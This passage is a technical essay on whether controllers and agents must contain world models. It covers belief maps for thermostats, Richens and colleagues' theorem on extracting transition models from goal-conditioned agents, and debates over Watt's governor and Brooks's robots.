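Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop, which has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading. Its surroundings may be complicated, but its beliefs never change because it has only one state to attach them to. Its single belief set is the whole regulating set. An observer can state this belief as "the world is in one of the states in which the door stays open, and it will still be in one of them at the next step". By the theorem, the doorstop has a model, but Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously.

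Their contrasting case is a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one remains. They expect the detective's belief sets to reflect what the detective actually knows, because the sets shrink as evidence comes in. They call the detective highly "intertwined" with the environment, meaning that success depends on feedback in both directions, but they don't yet have a measure of this. The thermostat falls between these extremes. In its cycle, knowing whether the heater is on reduces the possible temperatures from three to two. Virgo and colleagues place much of artificial life in this middle ground, including Valentino Braitenberg's simple sensor-driven vehicles.

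They also use the doorstop to reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Every successful regulator has a belief map, however it was designed, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one design method over another. A carpenter can make a good doorstop without any account of how doors move in a draught, but an observer needs one to write down the doorstop's beliefs.

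### The internal model principle as Bayesian filtering

The first belief maps used probabilities instead of sets. *Bayesian filtering* is a standard way to track a hidden state that changes over time. It keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) started from a machine and asked whether its states could stand for such probabilities.

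An observer can often interpret a machine as a Bayesian reasoner in more than one way. For example, one machine counts two kinds of observation, such as heads and tails, and has so far counted three heads and one tail. An observer who assumes that the coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start, interprets these counts as a 67% chance of heads on the next toss. Another observer assumes that the coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, with equal initial probabilities, and interprets the same counts as a 60% chance. Both interpretations obey Bayes' rule at every step, and nothing in the machine's workings favours either.

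Baltieri and colleagues use these ideas to connect the internal model principle with Bayesian reasoning. They treat a model as a function that maps a system's states to the model's states, as with the two-position switch that models the four-part day. Reversing that function gives a belief set, the times of day it could be, for each position of the switch. The set is {night, noon} for one position and {morning, evening} for the other. They prove that, for systems without inputs, any model of this kind yields a consistent case of Bayesian filtering with sets in place of probabilities.

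This interpretation does not use the observations. Suppose someone announces the part of the day at every step. A careful reasoner who believed "night or noon" and then heard "noon" would expect evening next. The switch ignores the announcement and moves to "morning or evening". Baltieri and colleagues make this consistent by attributing to the switch a blurred model of the day, in which either morning or evening can follow noon. Under that model the announcement is not useful, so ignoring it is not a mistake. A controller that runs unaided while on target counts as a Bayesian reasoner for the same reason.

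Belief sets that come from a function in this way cannot overlap, because each part of the day belongs to one position of the switch. The thermostat's belief sets do overlap, because at 20 °C the heater can be either on or off, depending on the thermostat's readings. The thermostat therefore has beliefs about the room's temperature without being a model of it in the control-theoretic sense. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control-theoretic definition is too narrow from a Bayesian point of view.

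### A changed room

If having a model meant something for behaviour, it should help to predict what a regulator does when its environment changes. The thermostat makes a simple test. Start it at 19 °C with the heater on, and change the room in one of three ways:

| Change to the room | Result | Are the belief sets {19, 20} and {20, 21} consistent with the new room? |
|---|---|---|
| Heating at 21 °C or above sends the room straight to 23 °C | Still cycles between 19 and 21 °C | Yes |
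| The radiator is twice as strong, so heating adds two degrees | Still cycles between 19 and 21 °C | No, since heating at 20 °C now leads to 22 °C |
| In hot weather the room warms by one degree with the heater off and two with it on | Climbs to 23 °C and stays there | No, since the room warms from 21 to 22 °C with the heater off |

The belief sets predict the result in the room that overheats, because that change affects none of the four entries they depend on, but they do not distinguish the strong radiator, which the thermostat can handle, from the hot weather, which it can't. To find out what happens in those two rooms, one has to run the thermostat's rule against each one, and the beliefs don't help with that calculation.

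An observer can still attribute a model of the cold-weather room to the thermostat when it fails in hot weather and the actual room overheats. Consistency depends on the thermostat's rule and the attributed environment, which need not be the real one. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor intended this, since they wanted to allow for a reasoner whose beliefs are consistent but wrong. The thermostat keeps receiving warm readings that are impossible under its supposed beliefs, and the definition does not restrict what it should believe after them.

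The theorem concerns one environment at a time, so it doesn't imply that a detective would cope better with a change of city. We would expect that because of what we know about people.

Other definitions test what a system does when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The thermostat follows the same rule in all three rooms, so on its own it would not qualify. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt. They showed that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a family of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their result assumes success under many changes, which is a much stronger requirement than regulating one room.

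### Real patterns and free choices

Before the theorem applies, an observer must choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as the agent's goal, and which regulating set to use. Each choice can alter the result. The definitions treat agent and environment almost alike, so an observer could make the room the agent and the thermostat its environment. The room would then "believe" that the thermostat is On at 19 °C and Off at 21 °C, and that it could be in either state at 20 °C.

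The observer is just as free to choose the goal. A thermostat with its wires crossed, which heats when the reading is warm, can drive the room to 23 °C and hold it there. If the good set requires 23 °C, this thermostat is a good regulator, and its belief set {23} is more precise than either belief set of the working thermostat. More generally, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that for any deterministic behaviour, they can construct a goal and an environment for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. If necessary, they choose an environment in which any departure from the behaviour makes success permanently impossible. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour.

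Virgo and colleagues reply that an observer's freedom has limits. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing beliefs and goals to a system is a stance an observer can take towards it. Taking the stance is optional, but they argue that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. The thermostat example supports them on this point. Once the observer has fixed a goal of 18 to 22 °C, whether a regulating set exists is a matter of fact, and in the hot-weather room there is none. But this fact is about the thermostat and the room together, so it doesn't show that the thermostat alone contains anything that represents the room.

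The 2021 paper by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor provides better evidence that interpretations depend on something inside the machine, because it proves that some machines admit only trivial interpretations. For example, an indicator lamp might light up after a warm reading and go out after a cold one. If it never fails, an observer can interpret the lit lamp as a belief that the room is warm. But if each reading has even a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving the lamp in the wrong state, every consistent interpretation must assign the same belief to the lit lamp and the unlit one. Admitting a nontrivial interpretation is therefore a real property of a machine, but a fault too rare to notice can remove it.

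*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on four prior commitments, including where its boundary lies and what counts as pursuing a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a feature of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of the system. The same objection applies to models that an observer attributes to a system.

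Virgo and colleagues suggest three ways to remove the observer, one of which is to study every division into agent and environment, every goal and every regulating set at once. Even with the division fixed, the thermostat and its room have 121 non-empty sets of joint states that the system never leaves once inside, and each gives a different belief map. A complete list would be objective, but it would not identify any one of the 121 maps as the thermostat's own beliefs.

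Another way is to score the choices numerically. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is an agent optimising some function rather than a device mapping inputs to outputs. This probability, which they call subjective, depends on the prior probabilities someone assigns to the possible descriptions. Ruffini's comparison of a system's record with the regulator on and off also produces a number, but a doorstop could score well on it, because a door that never moves has a shorter record than one that swings in the wind.

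The remaining suggestion comes from biology, where some theorists treat self-maintenance as an organism's most fundamental goal. The good set would then contain all the states in which the system still exists, and nobody would have to choose the goal. But a stone can exist for a very long time without sensing or doing anything, so it would be a good regulator with the same kind of trivial model as the doorstop.

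## Agents that can pursue many goals

An observer must already know how the room works to write down a thermostat's beliefs in the way Virgo and colleagues describe. Richens and colleagues consider a harder problem, in which the observer starts with no knowledge of the environment's probabilities and must work out its transition model from an agent's choices alone. They prove this is possible if the agent can pursue enough goals of the right kind. Two small plants show why the range of goals matters.

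### Two plants with the same controller

In one plant the next error is 2*x* + *u*, and in the other it is 4*x* + 2*u*, where *x* is the current error and *u* is the control. Without control, the error doubles at every step in the first plant and quadruples in the second. A controller sets *u* = −*Kx*, where *K* is a gain chosen by its designer.

If only errors matter, the designer minimizes the sum of *x*² over all steps. The best gain is 2 for both plants, because it removes the error in one step (2*x* − 2*x* = 0 and 4*x* − 4*x* = 0). Nobody could tell from this gain which plant the controller was designed for.

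Now suppose that effort costs as much as error, so the designer minimizes the sum of *x*² + *u*². For any plant of the form next *x* = *ax* + *bu*, the standard solution is

*K* = *abP* / (1 + *b*²*P*), where *P* = 1 + *a*²*P* / (1 + *b*²*P*).

Here *P* is the total cost of starting with an error of 1. The second plant responds twice as strongly to each unit of effort, so its best controller comes closer to removing the error in one step:

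| Plant | Best gain, only error penalized | Best gain, effort penalized equally |
|---|---|---|
| next *x* = 2*x* + *u* | 2 | 1.618 |
| next *x* = 4*x* + 2*u* | 2 | 1.901 |
| next *x* = −2*x* − *u* | 2 | 1.618 |

A controller that has both gains and a switch between them therefore distinguishes the first two plants. An observer who knows the form of the equation and the purpose of each gain can solve for the coefficients. If the first gain is 2 and the second is *K*, then *b*² = *K* / ((2 − *K*)(1 + 2*K*)), which gives 1 for the first plant and 4 for the second, and *a* = 2*b*.

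This formula does not determine the sign of *b*. The plant in the last row is the first one with both signs reversed, and it has the same gains. Both penalties treat errors of 1 and −1 alike, so adding more penalties of this kind would not help. A goal of moving *x* from 0 to 1 in one step would help, because it requires *u* = 1 in the first plant and *u* = −1 in the reversed one. A new goal adds information about the plant only if its best solution depends on a feature that the earlier goals did not determine.

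### The theorem

Richens and colleagues replace the linear plant with any environment that has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to each next state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent sees the state, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

A goal consists of one or more sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can require several sub-goals in order, and it can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes the goal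 as an input, so it can be given many different goals.

The failure rate δ measures the agent's competence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 30% of the time.

The theorem is that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

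√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the limits are:

| Depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

At a depth of 11 the estimate is crude, since a true probability of 0.5 could come out as 0.3 or 0.7. Depth matters more than reliability, because for any failure rate below 1 the limit on the error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. Even an agent that fails often must therefore contain an accurate model if it is competent at very long goals. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's training or internal structure.

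### How a bet reveals a probability

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose when the heater runs for an hour in a room at 20 °C, the room warms to 21 °C with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays at 20 °C. The agent receives this goal: "Begin by switching the heater on or off. If you switch it on, the room must reach 21 °C at most *k* of the next ten times you heat it from 20 °C. If you switch it off, the room must reach 21 °C more than *k* of those ten times."

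After the first action, the agent cannot improve its odds. It only has to bring the room back to 20 °C after each attempt, and it has unlimited time for this. The number of successes in ten attempts then follows the binomial distribution, just as the number of heads does in ten tosses of a biased coin:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Best first action | Allowed if δ = 0.5 |
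|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Off | Off |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Off | Either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | On | Either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | On | On |

The observer raises *k* from 0 and notes where the agent changes sides. An optimal agent changes at *k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. Any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would lead to the same change, so a finer estimate requires more attempts. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could change sides at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

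Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to heat the room at 20 °C and one for the result. With the opening action, *N* attempts make a goal of depth 2*N* + 1, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. The observer repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 combinations, and 50 attempts for each would require about 100,000 bets. Richens and colleagues point out that searching for the switch by halving the range each time cuts this to about 12,000. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at these bets, not at other goals of the same depth.

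The procedure misses rare events. In 50 attempts, an event with a probability below about 1.4% will most likely never happen, so the best bet is "at most 0" whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a million. An agent of this depth can treat both events as impossible without doing any worse, and the extracted model will do the same.

### Goals that need no model

The limit on the error becomes useless at a depth of 1. To find out whether this is a weakness of their proof or a fact about agents, Richens and colleagues studied agents with one-step goals, such as "be at 21 °C in an hour". They proved in a second theorem that even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its choices set no limits on any single transition probability.

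An agent that has to reach 21 °C in the next step only needs to know which action makes this most likely. If not heating succeeds 10% of the time, the agent should heat whether heating succeeds 70% of the time or 20%. The proof uses the extreme case of an environment where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, and the shared probability of a given next state can be anything from 0 to 1, so any choices an observer sees are compatible with any value of that probability.

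The choices still contain some information. If the agent heats the room to reach 21 °C, an observer learns that heating is at least as likely to succeed as not heating. But a ranking of actions isn't enough to predict how often any of them will succeed.

An observer who knows the form of the plant's equation can learn more from the controller. In a plant where next *x* = *ax* + *bu*, a controller that reaches any target *r* in one step must set *u* = (*r* − *ax*)/*b*. The observer can find *b* from how *u* changes with *r*, and then *a* from how *u* changes with *x*. This does not contradict the second theorem, which is about observers who have no such knowledge of the environment.

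Depth alone doesn't force an agent to have a model. For example, a goal might have a hundred sub-goals, each of which is to reach a certain temperature eventually: 22 °C, then 18 °C, then 23 °C and so on. The rule "heat if the room is below the current target, otherwise don't" completes the whole list with certainty, as long as heating sometimes warms the room and not heating sometimes cools it. The rule is the same whether heating warms the room nine times in ten or once in ten.

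*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relies on the fact that an agent that picks its actions at random will eventually reach every state in an environment of this type. Such an agent is therefore also optimal for any list of states to be reached eventually, however long the list. The bets differ because they contain sub-goals that the agent can permanently fail (for example, the very next state has to be 21 °C), and because the agent must choose which of two such goals to attempt before it has tried either.

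### Where a fixed-target controller falls

A thermostat with a fixed target is outside the theorem. It doesn't take a goal as an input, so nobody can offer it a bet. Its own goal is to keep the room at 20 °C for as long as it runs, and Richens and colleagues don't include goals of the form "always". A dial would let the thermostat pursue many targets, but the simple heating rule can meet these without knowing any probabilities. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a thermostat contains a transition model, but it doesn't show that the thermostat lacks one.

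*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much an observer can learn from a controller with a single goal. Each state has a fixed reward, and the controller maximizes the total over time. If there are *n* states and *m* actions, an optimal policy contains *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about its environment.

If a room has seven possible temperatures and its heater can be on or off, there are 2⁷ = 128 rules that assign one setting to each temperature. The proof shows that each rule is the only optimal one in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which rule is optimal therefore excludes all but 1/128 of these environments, which amounts to 7 bits of information. A complete transition model of the room needs 84 probabilities, six for each of the 14 combinations of temperature and setting, because the seventh follows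 from the other six.

Even the 7 bits depend on what the observer already knows. By this measure, the rule "always off" contains as much information as any other, although a broken thermostat follows it too. The observer learns about the room only because the rule is guaranteed to be optimal for a known reward. The calculation also assumes that all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. Real rooms make up a tiny fraction of these sets, because a room at 18 °C can't jump to 23 °C in one step. The number could be different for more realistic collections of rooms. An informal explanation of the result, *how much information does an optimal policy contain about*, acknowledges that the result is far from showing that the information inside an agent has the structure of a world model.

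### An experiment with built-in models

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents observed between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, estimated the transition probabilities and used those estimates to plan. The experimenters trained 10 agents for each amount of experience, each on different random data. The extraction procedure could use the agents' choices but not their estimates.

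The experiment used simpler bets than the proof, on whether an action would lead to a given state several times in a row or fail to do so several times in a row. The average error of the extracted probabilities was:

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer bets improved the estimates at first, but made almost no difference beyond a depth of about 100. A rough calculation suggests that the remaining errors were mostly the agents' own. An agent that takes 10,000 random steps tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error that remained. With 500 steps, there are only about five trials of each combination, and the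 average error is 0.14. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

Every agent, even the most experienced, failed completely on some goals. Each agent's failure rate in the theorem's sense was therefore 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing about such agents. The procedure still worked, and the error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its condition. Richens and colleagues conclude that a low average failure rate may be enough in practice.

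The experiment shows that the extraction method works on agents that have a model. But it provides no evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one, because the experimenters gave every agent an explicit model. They suggest applying the method to existing agents that learn to follow goals of this logical form, which would be a more informative test.

### Average competence and coin-tossing

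Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, supplies the missing theorem for agents that are competent only on average. The proof starts from the cost of a wrong bet. If the better side of a bet has a chance of ½ + *m*, and the agent takes the worse side with probability *w*, its success falls short of the best possible by a proportion of

δ = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

The loss from taking the wrong side of a bet is small when the bet is nearly even and large when it is lopsided. In the earlier table, the loss is 46% at *k* = 6 and 82% at *k* = 5. An agent that treats the room's probability of 0.7 as 0.5 makes only these two mistakes in the eleven bets from *k* = 0 to *k* = 10, so its average loss is 12%. An agent can therefore have a fairly small average loss even when its probability is off by 0.2.

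Nayebi's limit on the average error of the extracted probabilities has two main parts. One shrinks as the number of attempts grows, and the other is proportional to the average loss. With 1,000 attempts and an average loss of 2%, one version of the limit is about 0.055 + 0.03. More attempts wouldn't reduce the second part, because an agent can know nothing about a small share of the transitions and still do well on average, and longer bets on the other transitions won't reveal the gaps.

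The theorem of Richens and colleagues also assumes that the agent never randomizes. Cifuentes removes this assumption but has to require a failure rate below ½. An agent that decides each bet by tossing a coin wins half the time, whatever the probabilities are. This is at least half as often as the best possible agent, so the coin-tosser has a failure rate of at most ½ on these bets without knowing anything about the environment. The claim that even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough therefore holds only for agents that do not randomize. Allowing randomization also loosens the limit on the error. For an optimal agent, a probability of 0.5 and 50 attempts, the limit rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

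Cifuentes makes the result stronger in another respect. A bet on "at most 6 of 10" has a separate alternative for every possible order of successes and failures, 1,024 sequences across its two sides. Cifuentes uses bets with only two sequences, such as ten successes in a row against three failures in a row. In the example of the heated room, the chances are 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028 and 0.3³ = 0.027, so the successes are slightly more likely and the best agent bets on them. Varying the lengths of the two runs and observing which one the agent bets on reveals the probability of success, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

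Even the best agent almost always fails at these simpler goals. With a probability of 0.5 and ten attempts, the chance of either run is less than one in a thousand. An agent can therefore have a failure rate of 0 in the theorem's sense while hardly ever achieving its goal. A tester could not confirm this competence by counting successes alone, and would have to know the best possible chance of success.

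### Agents that cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues prove their theorem only for agents that see the full state. They leave open what an agent with a partial view, such as a room thermostat, would have to learn.

Cifuentes proves that the result for randomizing agents carries over unchanged to partial observation. The theorem even covers environments in which every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, even if the agent can't see them. An agent can meet the goal "heat the room from 20 °C ten times" without a thermometer if it acts at random for long enough. It needs to know the transition probability only at the start, when it chooses which side of the bet to take.

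Cifuentes points out limits of this result. After the first choice, the best policy acts mostly at random, so the bets require no skill at navigating the environment. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. If the agent were penalized for taking time, acting at random would no longer be the best policy, and the theorem might fail. An agent that always receives the same observation also could not learn the transition probabilities from experience, so it could satisfy the theorem's assumptions only by luck or if someone built the answers in.

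Nayebi gets a different result with goals that refer to observations. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observable behaviour in every task of limited length, and an agent then has no reason to distinguish them. An observer therefore can't recover the hidden transition probabilities from the agent's competence under partial observation without further assumptions. For example, a room might cool because of a draughty window or a badly insulated roof. If the temperature readings would be the same in both cases, whatever the heater did, no task about those readings could reveal whether the agent knew the cause.

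Nayebi does prove that if two histories of observations imply clearly different chances of success in a task the agent has to perform, an agent that does well must remember something that distinguishes them. This is close to Wentworth's argument about a summary made before the task is known, but Nayebi's version allows for imperfect agents. The result covers only the distinctions that the tasks test.

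### Whose knowledge is it?

In one respect, Richens and colleagues are right to credit the agent rather than the extraction procedure. The procedure is the same for every agent and every environment, so any information it yields about a particular room must come from the agent's answers. If the answers were arbitrary, the resulting numbers would be meaningless.

This is an advantage over the belief maps of Virgo and colleagues and over probes. Richens and colleagues point out that a successful probe can leave it unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or in both. Their own procedure gets the probabilities from the agent, but it also needs a list of the environment's states and actions, which the agent doesn't supply, because the goals refer to them.

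The assumption of competence is more questionable. To win the bets consistently, an agent must be able to judge whether an event will happen more or less often than a given number of times. This is already knowledge of a probability, and the theorem shows that an observer can extract it and how accurate it must be. This is plain in Nayebi's version for partial observation, where the agent reports its bet through a separate signal that has no effect on the environment, so it is in effect taking a forecasting test.

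Agents that are competent in the ordinary sense need not win such bets, and feedback controllers are a clear example. A controller with an integrator reaches its target in plants of very different strengths because it corrects its action as the errors come in. The bets rule out such correction because the agent must commit before its first attempt. A controller that estimates the strength of its radiator while it runs could hold any temperature well, but on its first day in a new room it would have no basis for betting on how often heating will succeed. After a month it might bet well, since it would have learned something about the room.

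The goals in the proof are also unusual. The explanation of the mutual-information result describes reward maximization as the more conventional kind of goal in AI theory, and an optimal policy for that kind of goal contains little information. The assumption is easier to accept for agents that do many different jobs, such as the maintenance robot. But to choose between a difficult repair and a search for an engineer, the robot needs only some idea of how likely each is to succeed, not the ability to judge every transition in its environment to within a few per cent.

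Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a model in the sense that a pocket calculator contains the multiplication tables. One can write out all the tables by pressing the calculator's keys, even if no table is stored in it. Their theorem shows that the agent's policy, taken as a whole, determines the model. They state explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. A designer could work out the best side of every bet in advance and store the answers in a very large table for the agent to look up. The procedure would extract an accurate transition model from this table, but the agent would never compare the predicted results of its actions.

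The procedure can also miss a model that is present. An agent with an accurate model may plan badly and lose its bets, and probing its internal activity might then find the model.

Richens and colleagues regard Conant and Ashby's theorem as an attempt at the same result. They reject it because they do not consider a deterministic policy, which could be constant, meaningful evidence of a model.

The number of steps in a task matters only when the goals require different actions. The regulator that always keeps the shutters closed, for example, does as well over a year as over an hour. Nayebi is therefore only partly right when he attributes the 1970 theorem's weakness to its short horizon and suggests that constant policies fail once a task requires coordination over many steps.

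### Changed environments

The earlier result about agents that do well under many changes to their environment comes from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). If such an agent is optimal, it must have learned the true causal model.

A causal model contains more information than a transition model. Suppose the state of a room includes the humidity of the air and the amount of mist on the window, and both change within the same hour. A transition model gives the probability of every combination of the two after each action. This is enough to plan for any goal, but it doesn't reveal whether the humid air causes the mist or the other way round. If someone then fits a heated window that stays clear, an agent that believes the mist controls the humidity would wrongly expect dry air. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly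 more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

Nayebi also finds that knowing the probability of each result of each action is not enough to answer questions about what would have happened in a particular case. If the heater was on and the room reached 21 °C, the transition model gives the chance of reaching 21 °C with the heater off, but it doesn't determine whether the room would have reached 21 °C anyway in that particular hour.

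The 2024 theorem is compatible with the internal model principle because the two results set different standards for the controller. A controller with an integrator contains no model of the plant and keeps working when the plant's coefficients change, but it only has to bring the error to zero eventually. Richens and Everitt require an agent to come close to the best possible performance in each changed environment. In the plants at the start of this section, the controller with a gain of 1.618 also brings the error to zero in the second plant, but it gives a higher value of the cost function than the gain of 1.901 does. To choose the right gain for each plant, a controller would need information that distinguishes the two.

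## Machines that regulate with no visible model

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not apply to a controller with one fixed goal, so it leaves open whether such a controller contains a transition model. Examining real machines can help settle this. For each one, we can ask what its internal state tracks and what change would make it fail.

### Watt's governor

The flywheel of a steam engine speeds up when the load drops or the fire gets hotter. James Watt kept its speed steady with a device that millers already used in windmills. A vertical spindle turns in step with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing up and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

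At a steady speed, the arms come to rest at the angle where the effect of the spin balances gravity:

cos θ = *g* / (*l* Ω²),

where θ is the arms' angle from the vertical, *l* their length, Ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Arms half a metre long stand at 44° at 50 revolutions a minute, at 60° at 60 and at 69° at 70. The load and the fire do not appear in the formula, so at a steady speed the angle depends on the speed alone. Below about 42 revolutions a minute, the arms hang straight down and the valve stays fully open, however slowly the engine turns.

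The governor's linkage sets one valve opening for each arm angle. A heavier load needs more steam, so the arms settle lower and the engine runs a little slower. The governor therefore falls short of its target, as proportional control of a heated room does, and it contains no integrator or other signal model. Reversing the linkage would make the governor fail completely. Without friction at the hinges, the arms and valve would keep swinging after every disturbance.

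### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous outside engineering with his 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* He contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target, measures the steam pressure, calculates the needed change in pressure and valve adjustment, and makes the adjustment. Watt's governor has no such steps, and van Gelder concluded that it regulates without representing anything. He proposed it as a better picture of how minds work than the computer.

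Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. His opponents can say that the arm angle does this for the engine's speed. Bechtel takes that position in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) and answers van Gelder's arguments one by one.

Van Gelder pointed out that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they don't need the word, because they all describe the arms rising with the speed and the valve responding to the arms. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that could. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between the arms' angle and the speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees and says that representation also needs a user. In the governor, the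 user is the valve, which Watt designed to use the angle as an indicator of speed.

Van Gelder then denied that the arms' angle even properly correlates with the speed, because the arms always lag behind a changing speed. On Bechtel's account, a representation can be late or wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which a radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation leaks, since detecting leaks is its function. The argument van Gelder considered deepest was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle to describe as one thing standing in for another. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a state can stand in for a quantity and also help to change it.

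Bechtel's argument is the stronger one, but it establishes little. The representation he identifies is a single quantity that tracks the present speed, which he calls "very low-level". It resembles the robot vacuum cleaner's record of its own position, and it makes the governor roughly a mapping model, because the valve opening is a function of the engine's speed once the arms have settled. Van Gelder's main target was a program that operates on stored symbols in separate steps, and he is right that Watt's governor has no such program.

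Neither philosopher was asking about a transition model, but van Gelder's comparison offers some evidence on whether the governor has one. His computational governor would need one figure for how pressure affects speed, to calculate the right change in pressure, and another for how the valve affects pressure, to adjust the valve. The real linkage replaces both calculations with a fixed ratio between arm angle and valve opening. Many combinations of the two figures would suit the same ratio, so nobody could recover them from the governor.

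Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, wrote down a model of the engine that could be attributed to the governor. They used active inference, a theory that describes perception and action as ways of reducing the error in a system's predictions. In their equations, the governor "perceives" and "acts" as if it were minimizing such errors. They conclude that the model is only an implicit description for an observer, and worry that almost any system can be described this way, which would limit how much the theory can explain about minds.

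### Robots that look again

A governor has one thing to control, but a robot has to move through rooms that change. In the 1980s most robot designers assumed that this required a map, a planner and a program to carry out the plan. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) rejected this design. Brooks built his robots from layers that work in parallel, each connecting sensors to motors on its own, and reported that they operated without supervision in ordinary offices. One of them, the six-legged Genghis, had 12 motors, 21 sensors and no central controller.

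Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A stored map goes out of date when someone moves a chair, but a robot that looks again sees where the chair is now. Looking again works well for finding out the present state of the world, but it shows the result of an action only after the robot has acted. A robot at the top of a staircase needs some other way to avoid falling, such as an edge sensor that its designer connected to the brakes.

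His robots also had internal state. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes Allen, an early robot in the series. Its lower layers steered it away from obstacles, which often took it off the course set by an upper layer. The upper layer tracked the robot's actual movements through odometry, which estimates position from the turning of the wheels, and sent down corrections. Allen therefore kept an estimate of its own movement, which would have been wrong if the wheels slipped. Brooks accepted this kind of content. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares his paper's title, reprints a later passage in which he says people misread him if they think he wanted no representation at all. He had rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world".

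Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles, which he described as thought experiments, contain even less. One has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side. If a lamp is to the right, the right sensor receives more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. It steers by keeping the two sensor readings equal. It stores nothing, so it stops when the lamp goes out. Connecting each sensor to the motor on its own side makes the vehicle turn away from the lamp.

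Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's vehicles and Randall Beer's simulated agents as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. The vehicles are evidence against the need for a transition model, since their wiring contains no prediction of how the light will change if the vehicle turns. But they are consistent with Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, because a fixed wire from sensor to motor makes the vehicle's action a function of the light it receives.

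### What evolution put into Beer's agents

Beer's agents are a harder test because nobody designed their wiring. He and his colleagues evolve small simulated neural networks. They score many networks on a task, copy the best with random changes, and repeat this for many generations. Then they study how a successful network works.

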